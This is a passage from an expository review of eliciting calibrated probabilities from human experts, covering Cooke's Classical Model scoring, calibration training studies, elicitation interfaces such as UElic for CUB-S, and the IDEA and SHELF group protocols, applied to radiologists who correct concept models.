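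Three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth lands in these bins with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After *N* seed questions, the analyst works out the share *sₖ* of true answers that landed in each bin *k* and computes

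2*N* · *I*(*s*, *p*) = 2*N* Σₖ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ*/*pₖ*).

The sum *I*(*s*, *p*) is the relative information, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the observed shares with respect to the expected ones. It is zero when they match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the expert is well calibrated and the seeds are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom when *N* is large. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the observed statistic. The closer the score is to 1, the better the answers fit the stated probabilities. A score near 0 means that a well-calibrated expert would hardly ever get so poor a fit by chance.

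Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the true answers land in her bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so the statistic is

20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × (0.139 − 0.094) ≈ 0.89,

and her calibration score is 0.83. The next table gives the scores for some other patterns.

| True answers in each bin | Outside the 90% range | Statistic | Calibration score |
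|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 of 10 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2 of 10 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

With ten seeds, the highest possible score is 0.83, because ten answers can't be split exactly into shares of 5% and 45%. An expert whose ranges contain every true answer scores lower, since a 90% range should sometimes miss. An expert whose 90% ranges miss on four of the ten seeds still scores 0.10, above the usual threshold for rejection. In his 2022 supplement, Cooke agrees that ten seeds can reveal only gross differences. He defends using ten as a compromise to avoid overburdening the experts, since the differences on real panels are usually large. The chi-square approximation is also poor with so few seeds, because the expected count in each outer bin is only half an answer for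 a calibrated expert.

Hanea and Nane use the 1, 6, 2, 1 pattern to show how arbitrary the score can be. They imagine two experts who give the same ranges on ten questions but different medians on four of them. One expert's medians are exactly right on those four, but the rules count a true answer equal to the median as falling below it, so that expert gets 0.39 and the other gets 0.83. They conclude that the score should not be used to separate experts who are both reasonably well calibrated.

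### Information, weights and the pooled judgment

An expert can be well calibrated with very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst then spreads the expert's probabilities evenly within each bin and measures how far the resulting distribution differs from a flat one over the interval. If bin *k* takes up a share *rₖ* of the interval, the information score for the question is Σₖ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*rₖ*). The expert's overall information score is the average over all seed questions.

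On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 get an information score of 0.55. Halving the width to 40, 50 and 60 roughly doubles the score, to 1.15. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because the expert has put 45% of her probability between 15 and 17. The experts in the older studies scored between 0.25 and 3.81, with half of them above 1.47. Being right does not improve the information score, so an expert can raise it at will by narrowing her ranges. Only the calibration score penalizes ranges that are too narrow.

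An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off *α*. The analyst rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose expert A has the 1, 4, 4, 1 pattern and expert B the 3, 2, 2, 3 pattern, and B is twice as informative. Before rescaling, A's weight is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 and B's is 0.0018 × 2 = 0.0036, so B gets about 0.4% of the total weight. To match A's weight, B would have to be about 460 times as informative as A, but information scores on a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three. Cooke designed the weights so that experts could not make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Information scores mainly affect the relative weights of experts with similar calibration scores.

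Multiplying by a p-value makes the model much better at removing bad experts than at ranking good ones. Even with many seeds, the scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so two equally good experts can end up with very different weights by luck. Hanea and Nane tell analysts not to take the gap between 0.83 and 0.39 seriously, but it gives one expert about twice the weight of the other if they are equally informative.

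To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn as *α* and combines the experts who remain. She scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke (2008) credits this idea to the statistician Simon French. He adds that some practitioners, notably Willy Aspinall, set the cut-off low enough that every expert keeps some weight. Cooke says this is not really consistent with the theory behind the weights but has worked well in practice.

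The combined judgment is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. If A gives a price an 80% chance of rising by more than 10%, B gives it 20%, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the pooled probability is 65%. For Brexit without a trade deal, Barons and Aspinall's panel estimated a median rise in food prices of 22.5%, with a 90% range from about 1% to 52%. In another variant, an expert's weight on each question depends on how wide her range is, so she can reduce her influence where she knows less by giving a wider range.

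The best cut-off often leaves only a few experts with any weight. In an ice-sheet study that Hanea and Nane re-examined, two experts received all the weight. The others still had some influence, because everyone's quantiles help set the intervals. Leaving out one expert with zero weight lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Researchers disagree about whether performance weights also predict better than equal weights on new questions.

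### A version for yes-or-no concepts

These ranges don't suit concept labels, because a lesion is either present or absent and has no median. A clinic could ask a radiologist how many films in a batch of 200 show a lesion, and score her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for that number. But she might do this well and still be poor at giving a probability for a single film. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect good performance on one kind of task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

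Cooke's 1991 book also has a version for event probabilities. The analyst sorts the expert's judgments into bins, usually ten, as for the expected calibration error, but lets the midpoint of each bin stand for all the judgments in it. Suppose bin *i* contains *nᵢ* judgments and stands for the probability *pᵢ*, and a share *sᵢ* of the events happened. The statistic for that bin is

2*nᵢ* [*sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*) + (1 − *sᵢ*) ln((1 − *sᵢ*)/(1 − *pᵢ*))].

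If an expert is calibrated and has made enough judgments in a bin, the bin's statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The analyst adds up the statistics for all the bins in use, compares the sum with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom per bin, and uses the resulting p-value as the expert's calibration score.

Suppose a radiologist rates 20 findings at 80% and uses no other probability. If 12 of the findings are present, the observed share is 60% and the statistic is 40 × [0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2)] ≈ 4.2. Her calibration score is the p-value, which is about 0.04. If 16 of the findings had been present, her score would have been 1.

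The score measures the strength of the evidence against her, not the size of her error. If 26 of 40 findings that she rates at 70% are present, she is off by five points and scores 0.50. If 260 of 400 are present, she is off by the same amount but scores 0.03. A radiologist who reads more test films would therefore tend to get less weight than an equally miscalibrated colleague who reads fewer. To compare scores based on different numbers of questions, Cooke uses the smaller number in the formula for both and leaves the observed shares unchanged. A clinic would have to do this too or give everyone the same number of films.

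When findings are rare, binning can give a well-calibrated expert a poor score. The imaginary radiologist who graded her judgments rated 960 films at either 1% or 5%. These all fall into the lowest bin, which stands for 5%, but only 12 of them, or 1.25%, show a lesion. The statistic for this bin alone is about 40, so her calibration score would be near zero even though her numbers were exactly right. Separate bins for 1%, 5% and 70% would raise her score to 1. A clinic could avoid this problem by asking radiologists to choose from a fixed list of probabilities that includes several small values.

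The measure of information also needs care. Hanea and Nane note that the version for events replaces the information score with entropy. Entropy is highest at 50%, so a probability counts as informative if it is far from 50%. On this measure, the radiologist who graded her judgments scores 0.61, and the colleague who said 4% for every film without looking scores 0.53. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the colleague would get 46% of the weight. Measuring information relative to the base rate of 4% fixes this, because the colleague then scores zero and gets no weight. This change would be consistent with the method, since the analyst already chooses the background distribution in the version with quantiles.

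A clinic often has only one radiologist looking at a patient's film, so she can be weighted only against the model. Cooke's 2022 supplement allows an "expert" to be a person, a computer code or a combination of the two. The clinic could therefore test the concept encoder on the same films as the radiologist and pool their probabilities. If she gives 70%, the encoder gives 20% and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the corrected concept value would be 57.5%. In the earlier invented example of malignancy, that would give a 33% probability of cancer, compared with 45% if her number replaced the model's. This would be a new use of the Classical Model, and its value would depend on whether the radiologist and the encoder make different mistakes, which the weights do not take into account.

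### How many judgments the test needs

The version for events has had very few real applications, and Excalibur, the standard software for the Classical Model, does not include it. One reason is that it needs many questions. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) cites a rule of thumb that each bin should have at least four expected events and four expected non-events. The example of 20 findings rated at 80% only just meets this rule, with four expected non-events. A 5% bin needs 80 judgments, a 1% bin would need 400, and filling all ten standard bins takes at least 288.

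Hanea and Nane simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering different numbers of questions. The experts' scores should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten questions, scores above 0.8 were more likely than scores below 0.3, so the test was too generous. With 100 questions, low scores became more common instead. One remedy is to replace the chi-square distribution with one simulated for the actual number of questions.

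They also proposed a new score that needs no approximation. If an expert is calibrated, the number of events in each bin follows a binomial distribution, so the exact distribution of the total across bins can be calculated. The new score is a two-sided p-value for that total. It can be computed for any number of questions, but because it uses only the total, errors in different bins can cancel out. Suppose a radiologist rates 20 findings at 80%, of which 12 are present, and another 20 at 20%, of which 8 are present. She is overconfident in both groups, but her probabilities imply 20 findings in total and 20 are present, so the new score is 1, the maximum. Cooke's score is 0.015. People's probabilities are commonly too extreme, so a test that can miss this kind of error is a poor choice for overseers.

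Hanea and Nane compared the scores on real judgments, using data from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. Participants gave probabilities for political events, such as Turkey releasing a jailed Kurdish leader by a certain date. They gave these probabilities directly, and the researchers sorted them into ten bins afterwards. Of the 150 participants, 84 answered at least ten questions, and none answered more than 96.

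The three scores often disagreed. Cooke's usual score and the version with a simulated distribution were within 0.05 of each other for only 29 of the 84 participants. One person who had answered 13 questions received 0.94 from Cooke's usual score, 0.98 from the simulated version and 0.21 from the new score. The scores agreed better for participants who had answered more than 20 questions, but the simulated version and the new score still differed by more than 0.7 for a few of them. All three scores could be used to detect someone who was badly wrong on many questions. For example, one participant with 41 answers had given a group of events a probability of about 35%, but only 9% of them happened, and all three scores were close to zero.

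With only 10 or 20 questions, the choice of formula can decide whether an expert looks excellent or poor. Radiologists may be easier to test reliably than most experts Cooke's followers have studied, because they can judge hundreds of films in a few days, while a volcanologist may have only a dozen usable seed questions. A test with hundreds of films would be realistic for common concepts but hard to arrange for rare ones.

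### Whether the weights reward honesty

Cooke requires the weights to work as a scoring rule, so that an expert who wants influence does best by answering honestly. He requires this because he thinks that nobody should gain by slanting answers towards a result they want, and that an expert's influence should not look haphazard. An analyst could instead ignore incentives and search for the weights that make the pool do best on the seed questions, but Cooke reports in his 2016 supplement that on real data those weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did.

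Cooke proved that calibration times information, with a cut-off above zero, is "asymptotically strictly proper". This means that, as the number of seed questions grows, an expert maximises her expected weight if and only if she states probabilities that match her true beliefs. The theorem requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. Without one, an expert could in principle make up for any calibration score above zero, however low, by giving narrow enough ranges, because information has no upper limit. The proof also assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) points out that this is often implausible.

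Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a positive incentive to report honestly on each question. Calleo lists him among the critics who object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Cooke and his critics can both be right, because they mean different things by "proper". Under the Brier rule, an expert does best by reporting honestly on each question. Cooke's theorem is about the average of an expert's probabilities over a set of questions, and it holds only in the limit of a very large set.

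In an extreme case, an expert who knows almost nothing can still get a perfect calibration score. Suppose there are 20 seed questions about percentages, and she is sure only that every answer lies between 1 and 99. On nine questions she gives quantiles of 0.1, 99 and 99.9, so the truth must fall in her second bin. On another nine she gives 0.1, 1 and 99.9, so it must fall in the third. On one question she puts all her quantiles at 99 or above, and on the last she puts them all at 1 or below. Her counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, so her calibration score is exactly 1. Her information score is about 2, higher than that of most real experts. An honest and perfectly calibrated expert would average a calibration score of only about 0.5. The theorem does not rule this out, because the truth does fall into her bins with the right average frequencies.

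Any analyst who read these answers would reject them, but milder versions would be harder to spot. For example, an expert could widen a few ranges after a run of narrow ones to get the right number of misses. She would not be reporting her true beliefs, and her weight could rise as a result. This matters less if experts don't care about their weights. A radiologist whose pay and reputation don't depend on her weight has little reason to do this.

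In his 2008 response, Cooke argued that rewarding single answers and building a good combined judgment are quite different goals, and he did not try to show that his weights reward honesty question by question. Nane and Cooke illustrate the difference with two forecasters who each give the probability of rain on 1,000 days. Both use each of ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on only 1 day in 100 when she gives a probability below 50%, and on 99 in 100 when she gives one above. Yet her average Brier loss is much lower, at 0.18 compared with 0.34 on a scale where 2 is the worst. Under the Classical Model, her statistic is above 500 and her weight is practically zero. Discussing an almost identical example in 2022, Cooke warned strongly against basing decisions on the second expert's forecasts.

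The example is weaker evidence against the Brier rule than Cooke suggests. The second forecaster can almost always tell whether it will rain, but she states probabilities too close to 50%. Someone who had seen her record could read her 55% as 99%. Even taken at face value, her numbers are closer to the truth on average. A clinic that wants the best probability for each patient should prefer a radiologist like her. Cooke's ranking makes more sense for someone who takes the numbers literally and for whom certain errors are serious, such as ordering a biopsy for every patient rated at 45% when only 1 in 100 of them is ill.

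Another of Nane and Cooke's examples shows that the Brier score can fail to distinguish good calibration from bad. If someone gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, her Brier loss is the same whether 50 of them come up heads or all 100 do. Cooke's test would reject her probabilities in the second case. A clinic could therefore pay its radiologists by the Brier rule and run Cooke's test on the same answers to find out whose probabilities it should not trust.

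## Training experts and improving the question

Paying a radiologist for honest reports or testing her with Cooke's method doesn't directly improve her calibration. Many psychologists think the main problem arises before she writes down a number. If so, she mainly needs practice, feedback on her past answers and a question that helps her think.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) distinguish feeling sure from translating that feeling into a number. Overconfidence could arise at either step. People tend to be right more often when they state higher probabilities, so their feelings contain information, and the researchers suspected that much of the problem lies in the translation. Suppose a radiologist says 90% whenever she feels fairly sure, but only 70% of those findings are present. Once she learns this, she can say 70% instead.

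Translation has limits, however. If she feels equally sure about easy and difficult films, no new set of numbers will separate them.

### Practice with feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report the best-known training experiments in *Training for calibration*. Participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions per session and gave the probability that each answer was right. After each session, they received detailed feedback on their calibration. Participants in the first experiment improved considerably over 11 sessions, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before the training began.

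One would expect such a quick gain if people mainly needed to learn which numbers matched how sure they felt. But the skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others.

Three to twelve months later, some of the trained participants took another test, described in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). It had 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. The researchers compared the trained participants with untrained people and with eight specialists who knew the research on overconfidence, including the researchers themselves. The calibration score in the table is the reliability term of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were correct, so lower is better.

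| | Untrained (12 people) | Trained (15) | Specialists (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration score | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers rated 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Correct among those | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Taking square roots gives a typical gap of about 11 percentage points for the untrained group and 7 for the trained group. The specialists knew that people are usually overconfident, but they overcorrected, and all eight were underconfident.

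The training did not improve sensitivity, which is in the last row of the table. Sensitivity is the change in average stated probability between the easier and harder questions, divided by the change in the share of correct answers, so its ideal value is 1. Participants overall got 81% of the easier questions right and 58% of the harder ones. With a sensitivity of 0.30, their confidence fell by only 7 points when their accuracy fell by 23. As a result, people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and how well calibrated they look depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The researchers conceded that the trained group may have been lucky to get a test about as hard as the ones they had trained on.

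A clinic that trained radiologists on obscure films could therefore make them underconfident about ordinary ones. It would do better to train them on a mix like the one they see in their daily work, and to report their calibration separately for easy and difficult films.

### An hour of training for forecasters

The strongest evidence that a little training can have lasting effects comes from the geopolitical forecasting tournament that supplied Hanea and Nane's test data. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost half a million forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to get an hour of training or none.

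The training explained how to think in probabilities, advised people to start from how often similar events had happened, and warned against overconfidence. It also included a short test with feedback. All the forecasters, trained or not, saw their Brier scores and a ranking. They were paid for taking part, not for accuracy. In the next table, confidence is the probability people gave to the outcome they thought most likely.

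| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone. About 1.4 points of the improvement came from lower confidence and 0.8 from better accuracy. The benefit did not fade over the forecasting year. Everyone was still overconfident when claiming certainty. Forecasts of 100% came true 84% of the time, less often than forecasts of 95%, which came true 90% of the time.

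These results may not carry over to rare findings such as lung lesions. The organisers avoided events they thought were less than 10% or more than 90% likely, and most of a radiologist's probabilities would fall in those ranges.

Training also improved the forecasts themselves. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that trained people had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained people in each of four years. Past experience in the tournament did not significantly improve scores by itself. Forecasters who revised their forecasts more often did better, and forecasts explained by reference to comparable past cases tended to be more accurate. Both findings are correlations, and more careful people may do these things more often and also forecast better for other reasons. Still, starting from comparable cases is sensible advice for a radiologist,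 who can often find out how common a finding is among similar patients.

### What makes feedback work

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters as groups with little or no overconfidence. The usual explanation for their good calibration is that they get fast, frequent and unambiguous feedback. A weather forecaster who gives tomorrow's chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, then makes another forecast of the same kind. But these groups also do their tasks for a living and may attract people who are good at them, so the comparison can't prove that feedback is the cause.

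There is a theoretical reason to think that feedback matters. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who learn each outcome before judging the next case should expect to be calibrated. Without such feedback, they should expect this only if they regard the cases as independent. Suppose a radiologist sees the same faint shadow on ten films. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it is a real lesion on all ten and a 30% chance that the scanner produced it on all ten. Her 70% is reasonable, but the share of lesions will be either 100% or 0%. If she learned the answer for the first film, she could correct her judgments of the other nine.

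Kadane and Lichtenstein therefore suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. Their argument shows why a clinic should not treat a radiologist's miscalibration on a group of similar films as proof that she reasons badly. It also suggests that learning the results promptly may help her more than a course in probability. The argument does not explain away the overconfidence found in experiments, and they did not think it did.

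The content of the feedback matters too. Outcome feedback gives people the right answers and perhaps a total score, while performance feedback compares their stated probabilities with how often they were right. For example, a radiologist might read, "Of the 40 findings you rated at 90%, 28 were present." With 40 cases, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so she can tell that 90% is too high but not whether she should say 70% or 75%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions of 200 answers gave people much more data.

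Even performance feedback does not always reduce overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict from five clues whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. In the first two experiments, neither outcome feedback nor ordinary calibration feedback reduced participants' overconfidence. In the third, an enhanced form of calibration feedback reduced it and made participants more willing to use a statistical formula that outperformed them.

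The tournament gives another reason not to rely on scores alone. Forecasters with two or three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one, although they had seen their Brier scores throughout. Questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, so forecasters often learned the results late. They also couldn't tell from a bad Brier score which way to adjust.

### Better judgment or just less confidence

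Training could reduce overconfidence just by making people less confident about everything, without teaching them to tell when they are likely to be wrong. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found signs of this among 70 Canadian analysts who took a commercial course of three to four hours. In each of two tests, one before the course and one after, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and were asked for 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true population.

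The course taught two main techniques. In the equivalent bet test, people imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning $1,000 if a wheel stops on a winning section. A radiologist who says she is 70% sure about a lesion should raise her number if she would rather bet on her answer than on a wheel with a 70% chance of winning, and lower it if she would rather bet on the wheel. The test resembles the lotteries economists use to pay people for reporting their probabilities, except that nobody is paid. The second technique is the premortem, in which people assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.

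Before the course, the analysts were overconfident in their ranges and underconfident in their true-or-false answers. Afterwards, their ranges were much better calibrated, but their true-or-false answers were more underconfident. Their average bias across both tasks fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1, but it was that small only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. People who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

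The study had no untrained control group, and the course warned much more about overconfidence than underconfidence. More balanced training might have worked better. But a concept label is closer to the true-or-false task, where the course made the bias worse. Before training its radiologists, a clinic should measure whether they are overconfident or underconfident. If their probabilities are already too cautious, a premortem that makes them doubt every answer could make their calibration worse.

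### How well doctors judge probabilities

Doctors can be good at telling patients apart and still choose the wrong numbers, so it is useful to separate the two skills. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied doctors treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they gave appropriate relative weight to the presence and absence of different symptoms and seemed to use the base rate correctly. Feedback might help such doctors a good deal, since they can lower their numbers without learning a new way of diagnosing.

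Clinical experience seems to help with some judgments and not others. Researchers collected probability estimates from 56 paediatricians at different stages of their training, covering 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. When predicting whether an X-ray would show pneumonia, more experienced doctors gave better-calibrated probabilities and were better at telling positive cases from negative ones. For throat cultures, the researchers found no regular improvement with training. These findings are only indirect evidence about radiologists, because the doctors were predicting X-ray results rather than reading X-rays.

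Kelly and Mandel cite research showing overconfidence in more specialised work too, among doctors making diagnoses and oncologists forecasting whether treatments would succeed in clinical trials. Their review lists a 2023 study by Doussau and colleagues as an exception to the general finding that performance feedback improves calibration. In that study, cancer specialists predicted the results of clinical trials. Trials differ from one another far more than chest X-rays do, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit for radiologists who get results on hundreds of similar films.

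Prompt feedback would be easier to arrange for some medical judgments than others. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* collected several doctors' probabilities for each patient during real care, and survival was a clearly defined event. A radiologist may have to wait months to learn whether a shadow was a lesion, and may never find out if nobody follows up with the patient. A clinic could instead train her on old films with known diagnoses.

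Inferring a doctor's probability estimate from her decisions is a poor substitute for asking her for it. Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that most doctors acted as if a patient had pneumonia once its probability passed some threshold, but the thresholds differed greatly between doctors. A yes might therefore mean "at least 30%" from one doctor and "at least 70%" from another.

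### Words, sliders and lists of options

Verbal scales are quick and familiar. Annotators used one for the original labels in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs that many concept models are trained on. For each group of options, such as beak shapes, they rated their certainty as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues point out that an annotator who chooses "probably" doesn't specify how sure she is or which other options she has in mind.

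Suppose an annotator chooses "dagger-shaped" from four beak shapes and marks it "probably". The table shows four of the many beliefs she might have.

| What she might mean | Dagger-shaped | Pointed | Rounded | Hooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure, and the only alternative is pointed | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% sure, and it could be any of the others | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% sure, and the only alternative is pointed | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
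| 55% sure, and it could be any of the others | 55% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Collins and colleagues call uncertainty between a few options narrow and uncertainty over all of them broad. Anyone using a label such as "probably" has to guess both the percentage and the spread, and these guesses can strongly affect how well a concept model predicts the species. For a yes-or-no concept such as "lung lesion", there is only one alternative, so only the percentage has to be guessed. A clinic could define "probably" as 70%, but a radiologist who was 85% sure would then have no accurate answer.

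Putting less emphasis on numbers does not seem to cure overconfidence either. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, tested a procedure that relied less on producing numbers and had people compare how well they knew the answers to different questions. Apart from a few small improvements, participants did no better than people in earlier studies. The researchers called this discouraging for anyone designing such procedures.

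A slider lets people express finer distinctions, and a clinic can score the results directly, but the starting point can affect the answers. If a slider for lung lesions starts at 50%, a radiologist who leaves it there might be torn or might have skipped the question. Starting it at the base rate of 4% would make more sense statistically, but the clinic still couldn't tell a considered answer from a skipped question. A slider with no value until she touches it avoids this problem, though people would still tend to round their answers. In earlier work, Collins and colleagues also found rounding when people could express their uncertainty freely.

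When a question has several options, the designer has to decide whether people must consider all of them. The tournament's interface required a probability for every outcome, and the probabilities had to total 100%. Moore and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that people give an outcome too much probability when they focus on it alone. The designer can instead let people tick the plausible options and divide the probability among those. This saves a lot of work when an annotator faces 15 possible wing colours, but it gives every unticked colour a probability of zero, including any she overlooked.

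Koriat and colleagues moderately reduced people's overconfidence by having them give reasons why their answers might be wrong. A radiologist, for example, could be asked, "What else could explain this shadow?" But Kelly and Mandel caution that elicitation methods that encourage people to consider alternatives to their best guess have received little support.

### How people labelled the CUB-S birds

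CUB-S is a set of probability labels for some of the CUB photographs, and one of the few collections of graded concept judgments from real people. Collins and colleagues built an online interface called UElic to collect the labels. UElic shows a photograph and all the options for one group of concepts, such as back colour or tail shape. An annotator ticks the options she finds plausible and drags a bar for each one to a probability between 0 and 100. If the bird's back is out of view, she can spread her probability over several colours instead of picking one.

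The 89 annotators came from Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each annotator gave probabilities for 28 groups of concepts on each of two photographs, for a total of 89 × 2 × 28 = 4,984 sets of probabilities. The researchers' concept models consistently got about half of these photographs wrong, so the collection contains a higher share of difficult cases than the original dataset.

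Participants earned $9 an hour, with a possible bonus for good work that raised it to $10. Everyone received the bonus, so pay did not follow a scoring rule and no participant earned more by giving better probabilities. CUB-S shows how ordinary people answer with a fairly careful interface and no training or feedback. It can't show whether paying for accuracy would have improved their answers. The participants were also not bird experts, whose habits might resemble a radiologist's.

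The probabilities cluster at 0 and 100, with a smaller peak at 50, where the bars started. The researchers think people rounded to save effort and that the starting value probably explains many of the 50s. Some people may really have thought the chance was 50%, but the data cannot separate them from those who just left the bar alone.

On average, the annotators gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much. Collins and colleagues suggest two causes. When several options were possible, annotators may have ticked only a few, leaving the rest at zero. For instance, they rarely chose "buff", a yellowish brown, even when it was appropriate. They may also have rounded very likely options up to 100.

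Part of this pattern may come from scoring the labels against the typical features of each species. But the researchers also checked labels by hand and found real mistakes. People who labelled the same photograph often gave widely different answers, especially for wing shape and wing pattern.

Another problem is that the bars do not have to add up to 100. Most people's totals were close to 100, but many regularly went over. For eye colour, where one answer normally excludes the others, a total over 100 suggests overconfidence or a misunderstanding. For the colour of a bird's upper parts, it can be correct, since a bird can be both brown and white. An annotator who gives both colours 90% may mean that each is probably there. If the software rescaled her answers to 50% each, she would appear unsure of both. An interface should make clear whether the options exclude each other, and ask about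 each colour separately if they do not.

Some of these errors are regular enough to correct afterwards. If options that people rate at 0 turn out to be present 3% of the time, a developer can treat each 0 as 3%. Collins and colleagues suggest adjusting for each person using a few of that person's answers. They also propose testing whether a well-designed course would make UElic's users better calibrated. They could not tell whether the interface caused the poor calibration or whether it was unavoidable with online workers. An experiment that changed the starting value, or required people to rate every option, would help answer this.

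### Asking a group with IDEA or SHELF

Two well-known protocols combine training, careful wording and discussion. Researchers in Australia developed IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". To find the probability of a lesion on a difficult film, a group of radiologists would go through four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each radiologist studies the film alone and writes down the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and her best estimate, in that order.
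2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. The radiologists compare their reasons and check that they all understand "lung lesion" in the same way. They do not have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each radiologist privately gives a second set of answers, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second best estimates, usually by taking their average. The analyst can also use performance weights from test questions.

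The first round of private answers keeps the group from following whoever speaks first. The second lets people use what they have learned without having to back down in public.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims for a judgment that the whole group can accept. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley designed it mainly for uncertain quantities. A clinic could use it to estimate what percentage of its patients with a certain kind of shadow have a lesion:

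1. The facilitator gives the experts a summary of the evidence, agrees the exact question with them and has them practise on another one.
2. Each expert privately gives a plausible range and then a median, which she thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below. She divides each half again in the same way to get the quartiles. In another version, she places counters in columns to show which values are more likely.
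3. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and shows them all together. The experts explain why they differ.
4. The group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Nobody has to adopt this as her personal belief.
5. The facilitator fits a distribution to the group's judgments and tells the experts what it implies, such as a 10% chance that the percentage is above 40. They revise it if that seems wrong, and the facilitator records their reasons.

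The tournament offers some indirect evidence on group discussion, because its teams worked somewhat like an IDEA group, sharing reasons online while each member kept her own forecast. Teamwork improved accuracy. Untrained teams were also less overconfident than untrained individuals (2.8 points against 4.3), but the difference was not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues note that groups can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, especially if the most confident members have the most influence. IDEA reduces that risk by keeping answers anonymous, while SHELF relies more on the facilitator.

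Both protocols take far too long for a radiologist correcting one concept during a working day. They are better suited to preparing a concept model, such as agreeing on what counts as a lesion, estimating base rates or labelling a small set of difficult training films. For these films, IDEA has the advantage of keeping each radiologist's final answer, so developers can see where experts still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

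## Doing without elicited probabilities

Payment, testing and training are all meant to get better numbers from the overseer, but a developer might doubt that they are worth the trouble. People can answer yes or no in a moment, while probabilities take longer to give and are often miscalibrated even after training. Perhaps overseers should give plain answers, or whatever numbers come naturally to them, and statisticians should work out how far to trust those responses.

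### Counting votes

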